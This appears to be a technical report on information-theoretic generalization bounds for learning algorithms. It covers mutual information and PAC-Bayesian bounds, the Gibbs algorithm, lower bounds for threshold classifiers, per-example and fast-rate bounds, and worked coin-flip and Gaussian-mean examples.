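# Information-theoretic generalization bounds for learning algorithms

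## What a generalization bound measures

In machine learning, generalization is a model's ability to perform well on data not used in its training. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the model does on such data than on its training data. Information-theoretic generalization bounds date back to at least 2006 and drew wide interest from 2016 onwards. They derive the limit from how strongly the model depends on the particular examples in its training set. A model that depends on them heavily has probably learned chance features of the sample as well as the underlying pattern, and those chance features will not recur in new data.

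Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, illustrate the problem with medical records that contain two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a disease. An intricate boundary between sick and healthy can classify every training patient correctly and still fail on the next patients from the same hospital. A simpler boundary makes a few mistakes in training but does better on new patients. In this example, the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. The bounds below do not address the separate problem of data from a different population.

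### The setting

An example Z is one data point, such as a patient's two markers and label. All examples come independently from a single distribution, which the learner does not know. The training set S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) contains n of these examples. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures the error of model w on example z as a non-negative number. This report repeatedly uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the squared loss (w − z)².

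A learning algorithm is a map from the training set S to an output W. The map may be random, because training often involves random starting weights or a random order of examples. The conditional distribution P(W|S) therefore fully describes the algorithm by giving a probability distribution over outputs for each training set. A deterministic algorithm puts all the probability on one output.

Each model w then has two risks. The population risk is its average loss on a fresh example, and the training risk is its average loss on the n examples in S:

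L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)]  and  L_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ).

The generalization gap is the expected difference between them for the model the algorithm outputs:

gap = E[L(W) − L_S(W)],

where the average runs over both the training set and any randomness in the algorithm. Anyone with the data can compute the training risk. Nobody can compute the population risk without knowing the distribution. A bound on the gap links the two, since expected population risk equals expected training risk plus the gap.

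A small gap does not by itself make an algorithm good. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same model has a gap of zero but may be useless. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) describes a trade-off in which fitting the data more closely lowers the training risk but tends to widen the gap. For an algorithm that picks the model with the lowest training risk in some class (empirical risk minimization), a bound on the gap also limits how much the output's population risk exceeds, on average, that of the best model in the class. This follows because the lowest training risk is on average no higher than the lowest population risk in the class.

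Where does the gap come from? If someone fixes a model before seeing any data, its training risk is an unbiased estimate of its population risk, and the average difference is zero. The gap therefore comes entirely from the dependence of W on S. Let S′ be a second training set from the same distribution, independent of W. Then

gap = E[L_{S′}(W)] − E[L_S(W)].

Both terms average the same function, and they differ only in whether the model is independent of the data set or was trained on it. Every bound in this literature limits how much that dependence can change the average.

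### Two examples with exact gaps

Two small problems, simple enough to solve by hand, will serve as yardsticks for the bounds.

In the one-bit example, the source is a fair coin with values 0 and 1. The algorithm trains on a single flip (n = 1) and outputs its value as the prediction for the next flip. Under the 0-1 loss, the training risk is 0 because the output equals the training flip. The population risk is 1/2 because the next flip is independent of the output. The gap is therefore 1/2 on every run.

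In the Gaussian mean example the training set holds n draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. The algorithm outputs their average W, and the loss is squared. The average W has mean m and variance v/n. A fresh draw Z′ is independent of W, so the variances add and the expected population risk is

E[(Z′ − W)²] = v + v/n.

A training draw Zᵢ is not independent of W. It enters the average with weight 1/n, which gives the two a covariance of v/n, and the expected training risk is

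E[(Zᵢ − W)²] = v + v/n − 2v/n = v − v/n.

The gap is the population risk minus the training risk, which is 2v/n. At n = 100, the population risk is 1.01v, the training risk is 0.99v and the gap is 0.02v. The gap equals twice the covariance between the output and one training draw, so in this problem an exact equation links dependence and generalization. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) do the same calculation in d dimensions in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* and obtain 2vd/n.

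The gap here shrinks like 1/n, which the literature calls a fast rate. Many bounds shrink only like 1/√n, the slow rate, so they overstate the gap by a factor that grows with n. This is not necessarily a flaw. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Bounds* that a bound built for a very general class of problems and algorithms will naturally be loose on many specific ones. Still, a problem with a known answer shows where the looseness comes from.

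### Three kinds of guarantee

The gap defined above is an average over all sources of randomness. Someone who has trained one model on one data set may want a stronger statement, and the literature contains guarantees at three levels.

The weakest guarantee, E[L(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ ε, holds on average over the data and the output. Most information-theoretic bounds take this form because averages are the easiest to analyse. The next guarantee holds with high probability over the data after averaging over the output. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, the average of L(W) − L_S(W) over the algorithm's own randomness is at most ε. These bounds are called PAC-Bayesian (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and many of them hold for all output distributions simultaneously. The most specific guarantee concerns a single draw of both the data and the output. With probability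 at least 1 − δ over S and W together, L(W) − L_S(W) is at most ε. This is closest to deep learning practice, where people usually train one network and use it. However, a single-draw bound applies to one particular algorithm, so it does not cover all output distributions simultaneously as many PAC-Bayesian bounds do.

The levels can differ a great deal. In the Gaussian mean example, the difference L(W) − L_S(W) has mean 2v/n but standard deviation v√(2/n), because the sample variance fluctuates from one training set to the next. At n = 100 the standard deviation is 0.14v, seven times the mean. The training risk exceeds the population risk in about 43 per cent of training sets, and these negative differences cancel most of the positive ones in the average. A correct guarantee at 95 per cent confidence cannot go below roughly 0.24v, twelve times the average gap. It cannot have a fast rate,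 because the fluctuations shrink like 1/√n.

The sample mean is deterministic, so the second and third guarantees coincide for that algorithm. They differ in a variant of the one-bit example where the algorithm outputs the observed flip or its opposite with equal probability. On a single draw, the difference between the two risks is then +1/2 or −1/2, each half the time, so its average over the output is zero for every training set.

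### Why bounds over a whole class fall short

The classical approach bounds the difference between population and training risk for every model in a class at once. Its central quantity for binary classification is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning labels 0 and 1 to those points, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, a threshold classifier on the real line labels a point 1 if it lies at or above some number w, and 0 otherwise. The class of all such classifiers shatters any single point but no two distinct points, because no threshold labels the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, although it contains infinitely many classifiers. On ten distinct points, it produces only 11 of the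 1,024 possible labellings.

If a class has finite VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two risks of every model in it differ by at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). No guarantee that holds for all models and all distributions can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constants can still make the bound loose. One standard version, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state in terms of the number of labellings, bounds the difference for threshold classifiers by 0.31 at n = 1,000 and 0.11 at n = 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

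Rademacher complexity depends on the training data. It measures how well the losses of the best-matching model in a class correlate, on average, with random signs assigned independently to the training examples. If the class can realize every pattern of right and wrong answers on the training set, its Rademacher complexity under the 0-1 loss is 1/2. The usual bound on the generalization gap is twice the complexity plus a term for the confidence level, so it exceeds 1, the largest value the loss can take, and is vacuous. Neural networks that can fit random labels perfectly come close to this case.

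Both quantities leave out the algorithm, and neither captures how the gap changes with the distribution when the class is this rich. In the one-bit example, replacing the copying algorithm with one that always outputs 0 reduces the gap from 1/2 to zero, although the class of possible outputs {0, 1} and the coin stay the same. The gap is also zero if the copying algorithm is kept but the coin is two-headed. Any single bound that covers all these cases must be at least 1/2. Bu and colleagues make a similar point about deep networks. A large network trained on labels unrelated to the inputs still reaches a low training error but fails on new data, whereas the same network may generalize well on meaningful labels. Uniform stability, which measures how far the loss can move when one training example changes, does depend on the algorithm, but its limit must hold for every possible training set,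 however improbable. These limitations motivated a bound that depends on the algorithm and the distribution together, which Xu and Raginsky present as a main advantage of their approach.

Hellström and colleagues mention promising steps towards applying the class-based tools to modern networks. The newer bounds are also harder to compute, because they use a quantity that depends on an unknown distribution, while the class-based bounds use one that depends only on a list of models.

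### Measuring dependence

To turn "W depends on S" into a number, one needs a measure of how far two distributions lie apart. The basic choice is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, taken under P:

D(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)].

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare a fair die with a die that lands only on even numbers. Each even number has probability 1/3 under the even die and 1/6 under the fair one, so the relative entropy of the even die with respect to the fair die is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is finite because no run of even numbers can completely rule out the fair die. In the opposite direction the relative entropy is infinite, because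 a single roll of 3 rules out the even die.

Mutual information applies relative entropy to dependence. For two random variables X and Y,

I(X;Y) = D(P_{X,Y} ‖ P_X P_Y),

the relative entropy between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy that a noisy channel flips with probability 0.1. Then I(X;Y) is 0.37 nats. A perfect copy would give 0.69, and a channel that flips half the time would give 0. With X = S and Y = W, the two distributions in the definition are the same pair that appears in the formula for the gap: the training set together with its own model, and a training set together with an independent one.

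Processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another variable, a result called the data-processing inequality. If Y passes through a second channel with the same flip probability and comes out as Z, then Z differs from X with probability 0.18, and I(X;Z) drops to 0.22 nats. A network's weights determine the function it computes, so the function carries at most as much information about the training set as the weights do, and W can stand for either.

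Information alone cannot bound a gap in the loss, because even a slight dependence could matter enormously if the loss took huge values with small probability. The usual safeguard is a condition on tails. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

log E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ,

which makes its tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Any variable with values in [0,1] satisfies this with σ = 1/2, and the average of n independent copies satisfies it with σ/√n. For a model fixed in advance, it follows that n = (2σ²/α²) log(2/β) examples suffice to bring the training risk within α of the population risk with probability at least 1 − β. Under the 0-1 loss, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that comes to about 1,060 examples.

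The Gaussian mean example does not satisfy the simplest form of this condition. As Bu and colleagues observe, the variance of the squared loss grows without limit as w moves away from the true mean, so no single σ works for every possible output. A bound that assumes a single σ does not apply to this example without modification, even though the true gap is only 2v/n.

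## The mutual information bound

The mutual information bound limits the generalization gap in terms of I(S;W), the information that the output carries about the training set. If the loss ℓ(w, Z) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for every model w, then

|gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n).

For a loss in [0,1], where σ = 1/2, the right-hand side becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts from an inequality named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any distributions P and Q, and any function F for which E_Q[e^F] is finite,

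E_P[F] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^F].

This change of measure bounds an average under P, which may be hard to analyse, using an average under Q and a relative entropy. To prove it, we define Q_F by multiplying the probabilities in Q by e^F and rescaling them to sum to one. Then D(P‖Q_F) equals D(P‖Q) − E_P[F] + log E_Q[e^F], which gives the inequality because relative entropy is never negative. The two sides are equal exactly when P = Q_F.

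Now let P be the joint distribution of S and W, and let Q be the product of their separate distributions, so that D(P‖Q) = I(S;W). For F, take λ(L(w) − L_S(w)), where λ is a positive number to be chosen later. The average of F under P is λ times the gap, which gives

λ · gap ≤ I(S;W) + log E_Q[exp(λ(L(W) − L_S(W)))].

Under Q the model is independent of the data, so each w can be treated as fixed in advance. Its training risk is an average of n losses with mean L(w). Because the examples are independent of one another, the exponential average of the sum factorizes into n equal terms, and the average of the losses is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n. The last term is therefore at most λ²σ²/(2n). Dividing by λ gives

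gap ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2n I(S;W))/σ, where the two are equal and add up to √(2σ² I(S;W)/n). Repeating the argument with negative λ gives the same upper bound on −gap, so the bound holds for the absolute value of the gap.

Using the difference L(w) − L_S(w) in F, rather than the training risk alone, matters for the proof. Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to the training risk and assert that it has parameter σ/√n when W is independent of S. This assertion can be false. If one model always has loss 0 and another always has loss 1, the training risk of a randomly chosen model is 0 or 1 however large n is. Subtracting L(w) first, as Hellström and colleagues do, fixes the problem and leaves the theorem unchanged.

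For a loss in [0,1], the bound is vacuous once I(S;W) reaches 2n nats. At 0.01 nats per example, the bound is 0.07, and it goes to zero only if I(S;W) grows more slowly than n. If an algorithm chooses among k models, I(S;W) is at most log k nats. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the gap is therefore at most 0.019, whatever the selection rule.

### The one-bit example

In the one-bit example, the output equals the training flip, so I(S;W) = log 2 = 0.693. With σ = 1/2 and n = 1, the bound is √(0.693/2) = 0.589, while the true gap is 0.5.

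In this example, the excess comes entirely from the sub-Gaussian step, not from the change of measure. For either output, L(w) − L_S(w) is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, so the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(L(w) − L_S(w))) is exactly log cosh(λ/2). The derivation replaces this with the larger quantity λ²/8. With the exact expression, the bound on the gap is (log 2 + log cosh(λ/2))/λ, which falls to 1/2 as λ grows.

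Unlike class-based bounds, this bound also adapts to the algorithm and the data distribution. If the algorithm always outputs 0, or if the coin is two-headed, the mutual information and the bound are both zero. The bound is less accurate for a coin with a 10% chance of heads, where the gap is 0.18 and the information is 0.325 nats, which gives a bound of 0.403, more than twice the gap.

The same case shows why the training examples must be independent. Suppose the training set consists of two copies of a single flip. The gap is still 1/2 and the information is still log 2, but putting n = 2 into the formula gives a bound of 0.416, which is smaller than the gap. The change of measure remains valid for dependent examples, but the reduction of σ to σ/√n fails because averaging identical copies does not reduce the fluctuations.

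### From data analysis to learning algorithms

The immediate source of the bound is a problem in statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) describes two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have blood samples and three weight measurements from 1,000 people. Alice computes how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change and reports the gene with the highest correlation. Some of that correlation is probably due to chance, so the reported figure tends to be too high. Bob plots the data first, chooses which weight change to study, discards half of the genes and then selects the most strongly correlated gene from the rest. Standard corrections for multiple tests assume that the analyst fixed the tests and the selection procedure before seeing the data, so they do not cover Bob's analysis.

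Russo and Zou describe both analysts in the same way. There are m possible estimates φ₁, …, φₘ with true means μ₁, …, μₘ, and the analyst reports number T, which may depend on the data. If every estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T; φ₁, …, φₘ)).

If the analyst chooses T in advance, the mutual information and the bias are both zero. Suppose instead that the m estimates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the analyst reports the largest. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the mutual information is log m and the bound is σ√(2 log m). For m = 1,000 the bound is 3.72σ, while the expected maximum is about 3.24σ. The ratio of the two tends to one as m grows, so no general bound of this form can have a smaller constant.

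This becomes a statement about learning when the estimates are the training risks of m models and T is the model the algorithm selects. Xu and Raginsky extended the result to infinite sets of models and replaced the information about the whole list of training risks with I(S;W), which is at least as large by the data-processing inequality but often much easier to calculate. I(S;W) also suits procedures with several stages, such as Bob's, because the information in the final output is at most the sum of what each stage reveals about the data, given the results of earlier stages.

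### The link to PAC-Bayesian bounds

Learning theorists had similar tools well before 2015. PAC-Bayesian bounds, which date from the late 1990s, compare the algorithm's output distribution P(W|S) with a reference distribution Q over models, called the prior, which must not depend on the training set. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, trace both families to an exponential inequality that Tong Zhang published in 2006. Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph contains a variant for the 0-1 loss. For a sub-Gaussian loss and a λ fixed in advance, Zhang's inequality implies that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

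E[L(W) − L_S(W) | S] ≤ (D(P(W|S)‖Q) + log(1/δ))/λ + λσ²/(2n),

for all output distributions simultaneously. It also implies a version that holds on average over the training set, without the log(1/δ) term:

gap ≤ E_S[D(P(W|S)‖Q)]/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The average version is the last line of the derivation above, with a relative entropy to Q in place of the mutual information. The following identity relates the two:

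E_S[D(P(W|S)‖Q)] = I(S;W) + D(P_W‖Q),

where P_W is the distribution of the output averaged over all training sets. The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_W. The best possible prior is therefore the algorithm's own average output, and with that prior the expected relative entropy is exactly the mutual information. Optimizing λ then gives the bound of Xu and Raginsky.

In the one-bit example, the best prior gives each output probability 1/2. A prior that gives probability 0.9 to one output and 0.1 to the other raises the expected relative entropy from 0.693 to 1.204, and the bound from 0.589 to 0.776.

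This best prior is usually unavailable because P_W depends on the unknown data distribution. Any prior the analyst can write down gives an upper limit on I(S;W) that exceeds it by the extra term. In the average bound, λ may depend on I(S;W) because I(S;W) is a fixed number. In the high-probability bound, the relative entropy varies with the training set, so tuning λ to it requires an additional term. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two earlier papers omit this term and therefore state incorrect bounds.

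### An exact formula for the Gibbs algorithm

For a fixed λ, one output distribution minimizes the PAC-Bayesian limit on population risk. It is the distribution that minimizes the average training risk plus D(P(W|S)‖Q)/λ. Writing γ for λ, the solution is

P(w|s) = Q(w) e^{−γL_s(w)} / V(s),

where V(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Gibbs algorithm, and γ is its inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. At γ = 0 the algorithm ignores the data and draws from the prior. As γ grows, it concentrates on the models with the lowest training risk.

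For this algorithm the relation between information and generalization is an equality. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, proved that

gap = (I(S;W) + L(S;W))/γ.

Here L(S;W) is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which swaps the two distributions in the relative entropy that defines mutual information, giving D(P_S P_W‖P_{S,W}). The sum in the numerator is the symmetrized information.

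The proof starts from the sum of the two relative entropies, where terms that depend only on W or only on S cancel because the joint distribution and the product have the same marginal distributions. This leaves the average of log P(W|S) under the joint distribution minus its average under the product. For the Gibbs algorithm, log P(W|S) = log Q(W) − γL_S(W) − log V(S). The terms log Q(W) and log V(S) cancel for the same reason, leaving γ times the gap. The proof does not require independent examples or any condition on the tails of the loss.

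The equality implies that the gap of a Gibbs algorithm is never negative, and it also improves the rate. Since L(S;W) is non-negative, I(S;W) is at most γ times the gap. Substituting this into the mutual information bound and solving for the gap gives gap ≤ 2σ²γ/n, which is a fast rate when γ is fixed. For a loss in [0,1], γ = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0005. Xu and Raginsky's direct argument bounds I(S;W) by 2γ and gives only √(γ/n) ≈ 0.032. If γ increases with n to fit the data more closely, part of this advantage is lost. At γ = √n, the bound is 1/(2√n).

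A longer paper, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, works out the case of estimating a mean with squared loss. With a Gaussian prior of variance v₀ and data of variance v, the gap is

2v₀v / (n(v₀ + 1/(2γ))).

As γ goes to infinity, the gap tends to 2v/n, the exact gap of the sample mean, while the symmetrized information grows without bound. With v = v₀ = 1 and n = 100, for example, raising γ from 50 to 5,000 increases the information from 0.99 to 100 nats but the gap only from 0.0198 to 0.0200.

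### When the information is infinite

In the Gaussian mean example, the training set determines the sample mean exactly, so P(W|S) puts all its probability on one point. The average output distribution P_W is Gaussian and gives every single point probability zero. The relative entropy between them is infinite for every training set, so I(S;W) is infinite too. The mutual information is also infinite for any deterministic algorithm whose output has a continuous distribution. Switching to a bounded loss does not make it finite, because the loss does not appear in I(S;W).

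The mutual information is infinite because every further digit of the sample mean adds about 2.3 nats. With v = 1 and n = 100, the sample mean carries about 6.0 nats when rounded to three decimal places and 12.9 when rounded to six. The later digits add as much information as the early ones but have almost no effect on the loss.

Adding noise makes the information finite. If the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² to the sample mean, then

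I(S;W) = ½ log(1 + v/(nτ²)).

With v = 1, n = 100 and τ² = 0.01, this is 0.35 nats. The noise raises the population risk and the training risk by the same amount, τ², so the gap remains exactly 2v/n. Varying τ can therefore give the mutual information any positive value without changing the gap. The bound guarantees a small gap when the information is small, but the gap can also be small when the information is large.

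The mutual information can still be too large when the weights have finite precision. If a deterministic training procedure yields different weights for every possible training set, the weights identify the data, and I(S;W) equals the entropy of the whole training set, which is n times the entropy of one example. The n cancels in the bound, so more data does not improve it. One remedy is to measure the information that W contains about each example separately. For the Gaussian mean, this information is finite when n is at least 2.

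### The lower bound for thresholds

Randomizing the output removes the infinity for the Gaussian mean, but it is not enough for threshold classifiers on the points 1, …, N, a class of VC dimension 1. A learner is proper if it always outputs a threshold, and consistent if it makes no training errors whenever some threshold makes none. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, proved that for every proper and consistent learner, randomized or not, some distribution of correctly labelled examples makes I(S;W) at least of order (log log N)/n² bits. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, improved this lower bound to order log log N bits for all n ≥ 2.

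The proof is easiest to follow for deterministic learners. It uses training sets with n − 2 copies of the point 1 labelled 0, one point i labelled 0 and one larger point j labelled 1. A consistent learner must place its threshold above i and no higher than j. An N-by-N table lists the learner's threshold for i and j in row i, column j, and again in row j, column i. The diagonal contains the numbers 1, …, N in order. If N is a power of two, some row must contain at least 1 + log₂ N different numbers. At most one of them appears only on the diagonal, so at least ½ log₂ N different thresholds lie on one side of the diagonal in that row.

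The count for the row follows by induction on doublings of N. When N doubles, the upper-left quarter of the new table has a row with the required count of different numbers, all in the lower half of the domain. The lower-right quarter has a column with as many, all in the upper half. The entry where that row and column cross is new to the row if it lies in the upper half and new to the column if it lies in the lower half, so each doubling adds one number to one of them. Because the table is symmetric, a column with that many different numbers implies a row with as many.

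Bassily and colleagues then choose a distribution suited to this row. It puts most of its probability on the point 1, a little on the point that indexes the row, and the rest on the points that produce different answers. If the training set contains one example of each of the two rare kinds, the output reveals which of about ½ log₂ N points was drawn, which gives about log log N bits of information. In the original proof, the two rare examples had to be in fixed positions in the training set, which happens with probability of order 1/n². Nachum and colleagues observed that shuffling the examples before training never increases the information. The rare examples can then appear anywhere, and the probability no longer shrinks with n.

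Bassily and colleagues show that the order log log N is also achievable. If a learner picks uniformly among all consistent thresholds, I(S;W) is at most log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits. For 64-bit numbers that is 7 bits, or 4.9 nats, which bounds the generalization gap at 0.05 when n = 1,000. The limitation is therefore mild for data stored on a computer, but it becomes serious on an infinite domain such as the real line, where no finite limit on I(S;W) can hold for all distributions, even though thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn. Nachum and colleagues extend the lower bound to classes of any VC dimension d, where it is of order d log log(N/d) bits.

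The bad distribution depends on the learner, so this result does not rule out learners that reveal little information when designed for a particular input distribution. Bassily and colleagues show that a learner that knows the input distribution needs to reveal only order d log n bits for any class of VC dimension d. Nachum and Yehudayoff (2018), in *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning*, found that some proper learner reveals only order d bits for most of the classifiers in such a class.

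Splitting the data also avoids the lower bound. Xu and Raginsky analyse a learner that uses n₁ examples to reduce the class to one classifier per possible labelling of those examples, then picks the one with the lowest risk on the other n₂ examples. For thresholds, there are at most n₁ + 1 such classifiers, so the gap measured on the second part is at most √(log(n₁ + 1)/(2n₂)). With 500 examples in each part, this is 0.08 for any domain. The lower bound does not apply because the learner need not be consistent, and because the gap bound depends only on the information about the second part.

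A simple threshold learner on the real line can generalize well even when its output carries infinite information about the training data. The learner places its threshold at the smallest training point labelled 1, or labels everything 0 if there is no such point. For continuous inputs, the threshold reproduces a training point exactly, so the mutual information is infinite. The learner misclassifies a fresh point only if that point is the smallest of all n + 1 points with true label 1. By symmetry, this has probability at most 1/(n + 1). The training risk is zero, so the expected generalization gap is also at most 1/(n + 1). Conditional mutual information stays finite for this learner because it counts at most one bit per example. Hanneke and Wang (2026) study this quantity for classes of finite VC dimension in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*.

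## Measuring information one example at a time

The sample mean gives an infinite I(S;W) because it is an exact function of the whole training set. A single example has a much weaker connection to it: someone who knows only the sample mean can say little about Z₁. The individual-sample bound of Bu and colleagues uses only this weaker connection, through the information I(W;Zᵢ) between the output and each example separately:

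|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)).

To derive it, we split the gap into one term per example:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[L(W)] − E[ℓ(W, Zᵢ)]).

Each term is the generalization gap of an algorithm that trains on Zᵢ alone and whose randomness includes the other examples. The mutual information bound with n = 1 therefore bounds each term by √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)), and averaging the n bounds gives the result.

For independent examples, this bound is never looser than the bound with I(S;W). The chain rule of mutual information splits I(S;W) into a sum of the terms I(W;Zᵢ | Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁), the information about each example once the earlier ones are known. Because the examples are independent, each term equals the information that W and the earlier examples jointly carry about Zᵢ, which is at least I(W;Zᵢ). The sum of the I(W;Zᵢ) is therefore at most I(S;W). The square root is concave, so an average of square roots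 never exceeds the square root of the average, and

(1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)) ≤ √(2σ² Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ)/n) ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n).

Suppose an algorithm sees two fair coin flips and outputs the first. Its generalization gap is 0.25, because its loss is 0 on the first flip and 1/2 on average on the second. The full bound is 0.416. The per-example bound is 0.294, the average of 0.589 for the first flip and 0 for the second.

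When an algorithm treats its examples unequally, as here, averaging over the examples before measuring information can tighten the bound. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures*, first average the n joint distributions of W and Zᵢ, then take the relative entropy between this average and the product distribution. In the two-flip example, a flip drawn at random from the training set matches the output with probability 0.75, and the bound falls to 0.256. If the algorithm treats all examples alike, both methods give the same bound.

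The derivation of the per-example bound doesn't use independence between examples. For two copies of a single flip, the per-example formula gives 0.589, which is a valid bound on the true gap of 0.5, while the full formula fell below that gap.

### The Gaussian mean example

The squared correlation between the sample mean and one of its n draws is 1/n, so for n ≥ 2

I(W;Zᵢ) = ½ log(n/(n − 1)).

At n = 100 this is 0.0050 nats. The squared loss has no single σ that works for every w, but Bu and colleagues need a tail condition only for the loss of a random W paired with an independent Z. That loss is a squared Gaussian with mean s = v(n + 1)/n. Its upper tail is too heavy for the sub-Gaussian condition, but an upper limit on the gap requires control only of unusually small losses, and on that side the loss satisfies the condition with σ = √2·s. The bound is then

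gap ≤ 2s√(½ log(n/(n − 1))),

or 0.143v at n = 100, where the true gap is 0.02v. For large n the bound behaves like v√(2/n). At n = 10,000 it is 0.0141v against a true gap of 0.0002v, so the overestimate has grown from a factor of 7 to a factor of 71.

In another example from Bu and colleagues, the per-example bound is tight for large n despite its square root. The data are standard Gaussian vectors in the plane, a model is a direction w, and the loss is minus the inner product of w and Z. The algorithm picks the direction of the sample mean. I(S;W) is again infinite, and the gap is √(π/(2n)), which shrinks at the slow 1/√n rate and equals 0.125 at n = 100. For large n, I(W;Zᵢ) is close to π/(4n), so with σ = 1 the per-example bound also approaches √(π/(2n)).

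Per-example information is also easier to estimate from simulations. Bu and colleagues trained a two-parameter logistic regression on 5,000 independent training sets and estimated I(W;Zᵢ) with a nearest-neighbour method. The resulting bound fell with n in much the same way as the measured generalization gap. Each example has three coordinates, so estimating I(S;W) at n = 100 would involve a 300-dimensional training set.

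### Recovering the fast rate

In the Gaussian mean example, the information per example already shrinks like 1/n. The bound is slow because σ stays constant while the information goes under a square root. Writing a = W − m and b = Zᵢ − m, the squared loss is

(W − Zᵢ)² = a² − 2ab + b².

The term b² does not involve the model, so its average is the same whether or not W was trained on Zᵢ. It therefore contributes nothing to the gap, but it accounts for almost all of the loss's variance.

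*Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by subtracting the loss of the best fixed model w*, which here is m. The excess loss r(w, z) = ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z) has the same gap as the loss because w* does not depend on the data. In the Gaussian example r = a² − 2ab, and its standard deviation for independent W and Z is only about 2v/√n. Wu and colleagues use σ² = 8v²/n, which gives a bound of 0.0284v at n = 100 and a rate of 1/n. The excess loss r satisfies the sub-Gaussian inequality only for a limited range of λ, but at n = 100 that range includes the value used in the bound. The bound still exceeds the true gap of 2v/n because of the constant 8. The leading term of the exact calculation is half as large, and using it makes the bound approach 2v/n.

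This repair still requires someone to work out how σ changes with n. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a condition with fixed constants, the (η, c)-central condition. For some η > 0 and some c between 0 and 1, it requires

log E[e^{−ηr(W,Z)}] ≤ −cη E[r(W,Z)],

where W and Z are independent and the mean excess loss is positive. A σ-sub-Gaussian excess loss satisfies the condition if ησ²/2 is at most (1 − c) times its mean. In other words, the fluctuations of the excess loss must shrink along with its mean. In the Gaussian example the mean is v/n and the variance about 4v²/n, so both shrink at the same rate.

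Under this condition, a change of measure applied to −ηr gives a bound with no square root:

gap ≤ (1/(cηn)) Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ) + ((1 − c)/c) · E[L_S(W) − L_S(w*)].

For an algorithm that minimizes the training risk, the last term is never positive. With η = 1/(8v) and c = 1/2, the bound for the Gaussian mean is about 7v/n, or 0.070v at n = 100. The bound is 3.5 times the true gap, but this factor no longer grows with n. The condition must apply to the excess loss, because when Wu and colleagues impose it on the loss itself with fixed η and c, the bound does not go to zero.

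Some problems fail the condition because their gap really does shrink slowly. Suppose an algorithm predicts the majority outcome of n fair coin flips. Both possible predictions have a population risk of 1/2, so the mean excess loss is zero, but on any one flip the two losses differ by 1. The algorithm picks whichever side came up more often in training, which lowers the training risk and makes the gap about 0.4/√n.

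### An exactly tight bound

Zhou, Tian and Liu (2023) proved in *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem* that, with three changes, the per-example approach can also give the exact gap for the Gaussian mean. They apply the change of measure to L(W) − ℓ(W, Zᵢ) instead of the loss, do so separately for each value of Zᵢ, and compare P(W|Zᵢ) with a freely chosen reference distribution Q instead of the average output distribution P_W.

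In the Gaussian example, L(W) − ℓ(W, Zᵢ) = v − b² + 2ab. With Zᵢ fixed, b is constant and only 2ab varies. The output given Zᵢ is Gaussian with mean m + b/n and variance (n − 1)v/n². Zhou and colleagues choose a Q with the same variance but mean m. Averaged over Zᵢ, the relative entropy is 1/(2(n − 1)), and the logarithm of the exponential average, after centring, is 2λ²v²(n − 1)/n². The bound is the sum of these two terms divided by λ, and its minimum over λ is exactly 2v/n. The bound is tight because, for each Zᵢ, the log ratio of P(W|Zᵢ) to Q is a linear function of L(W) − ℓ(W, Zᵢ), so the change of measure holds with equality.

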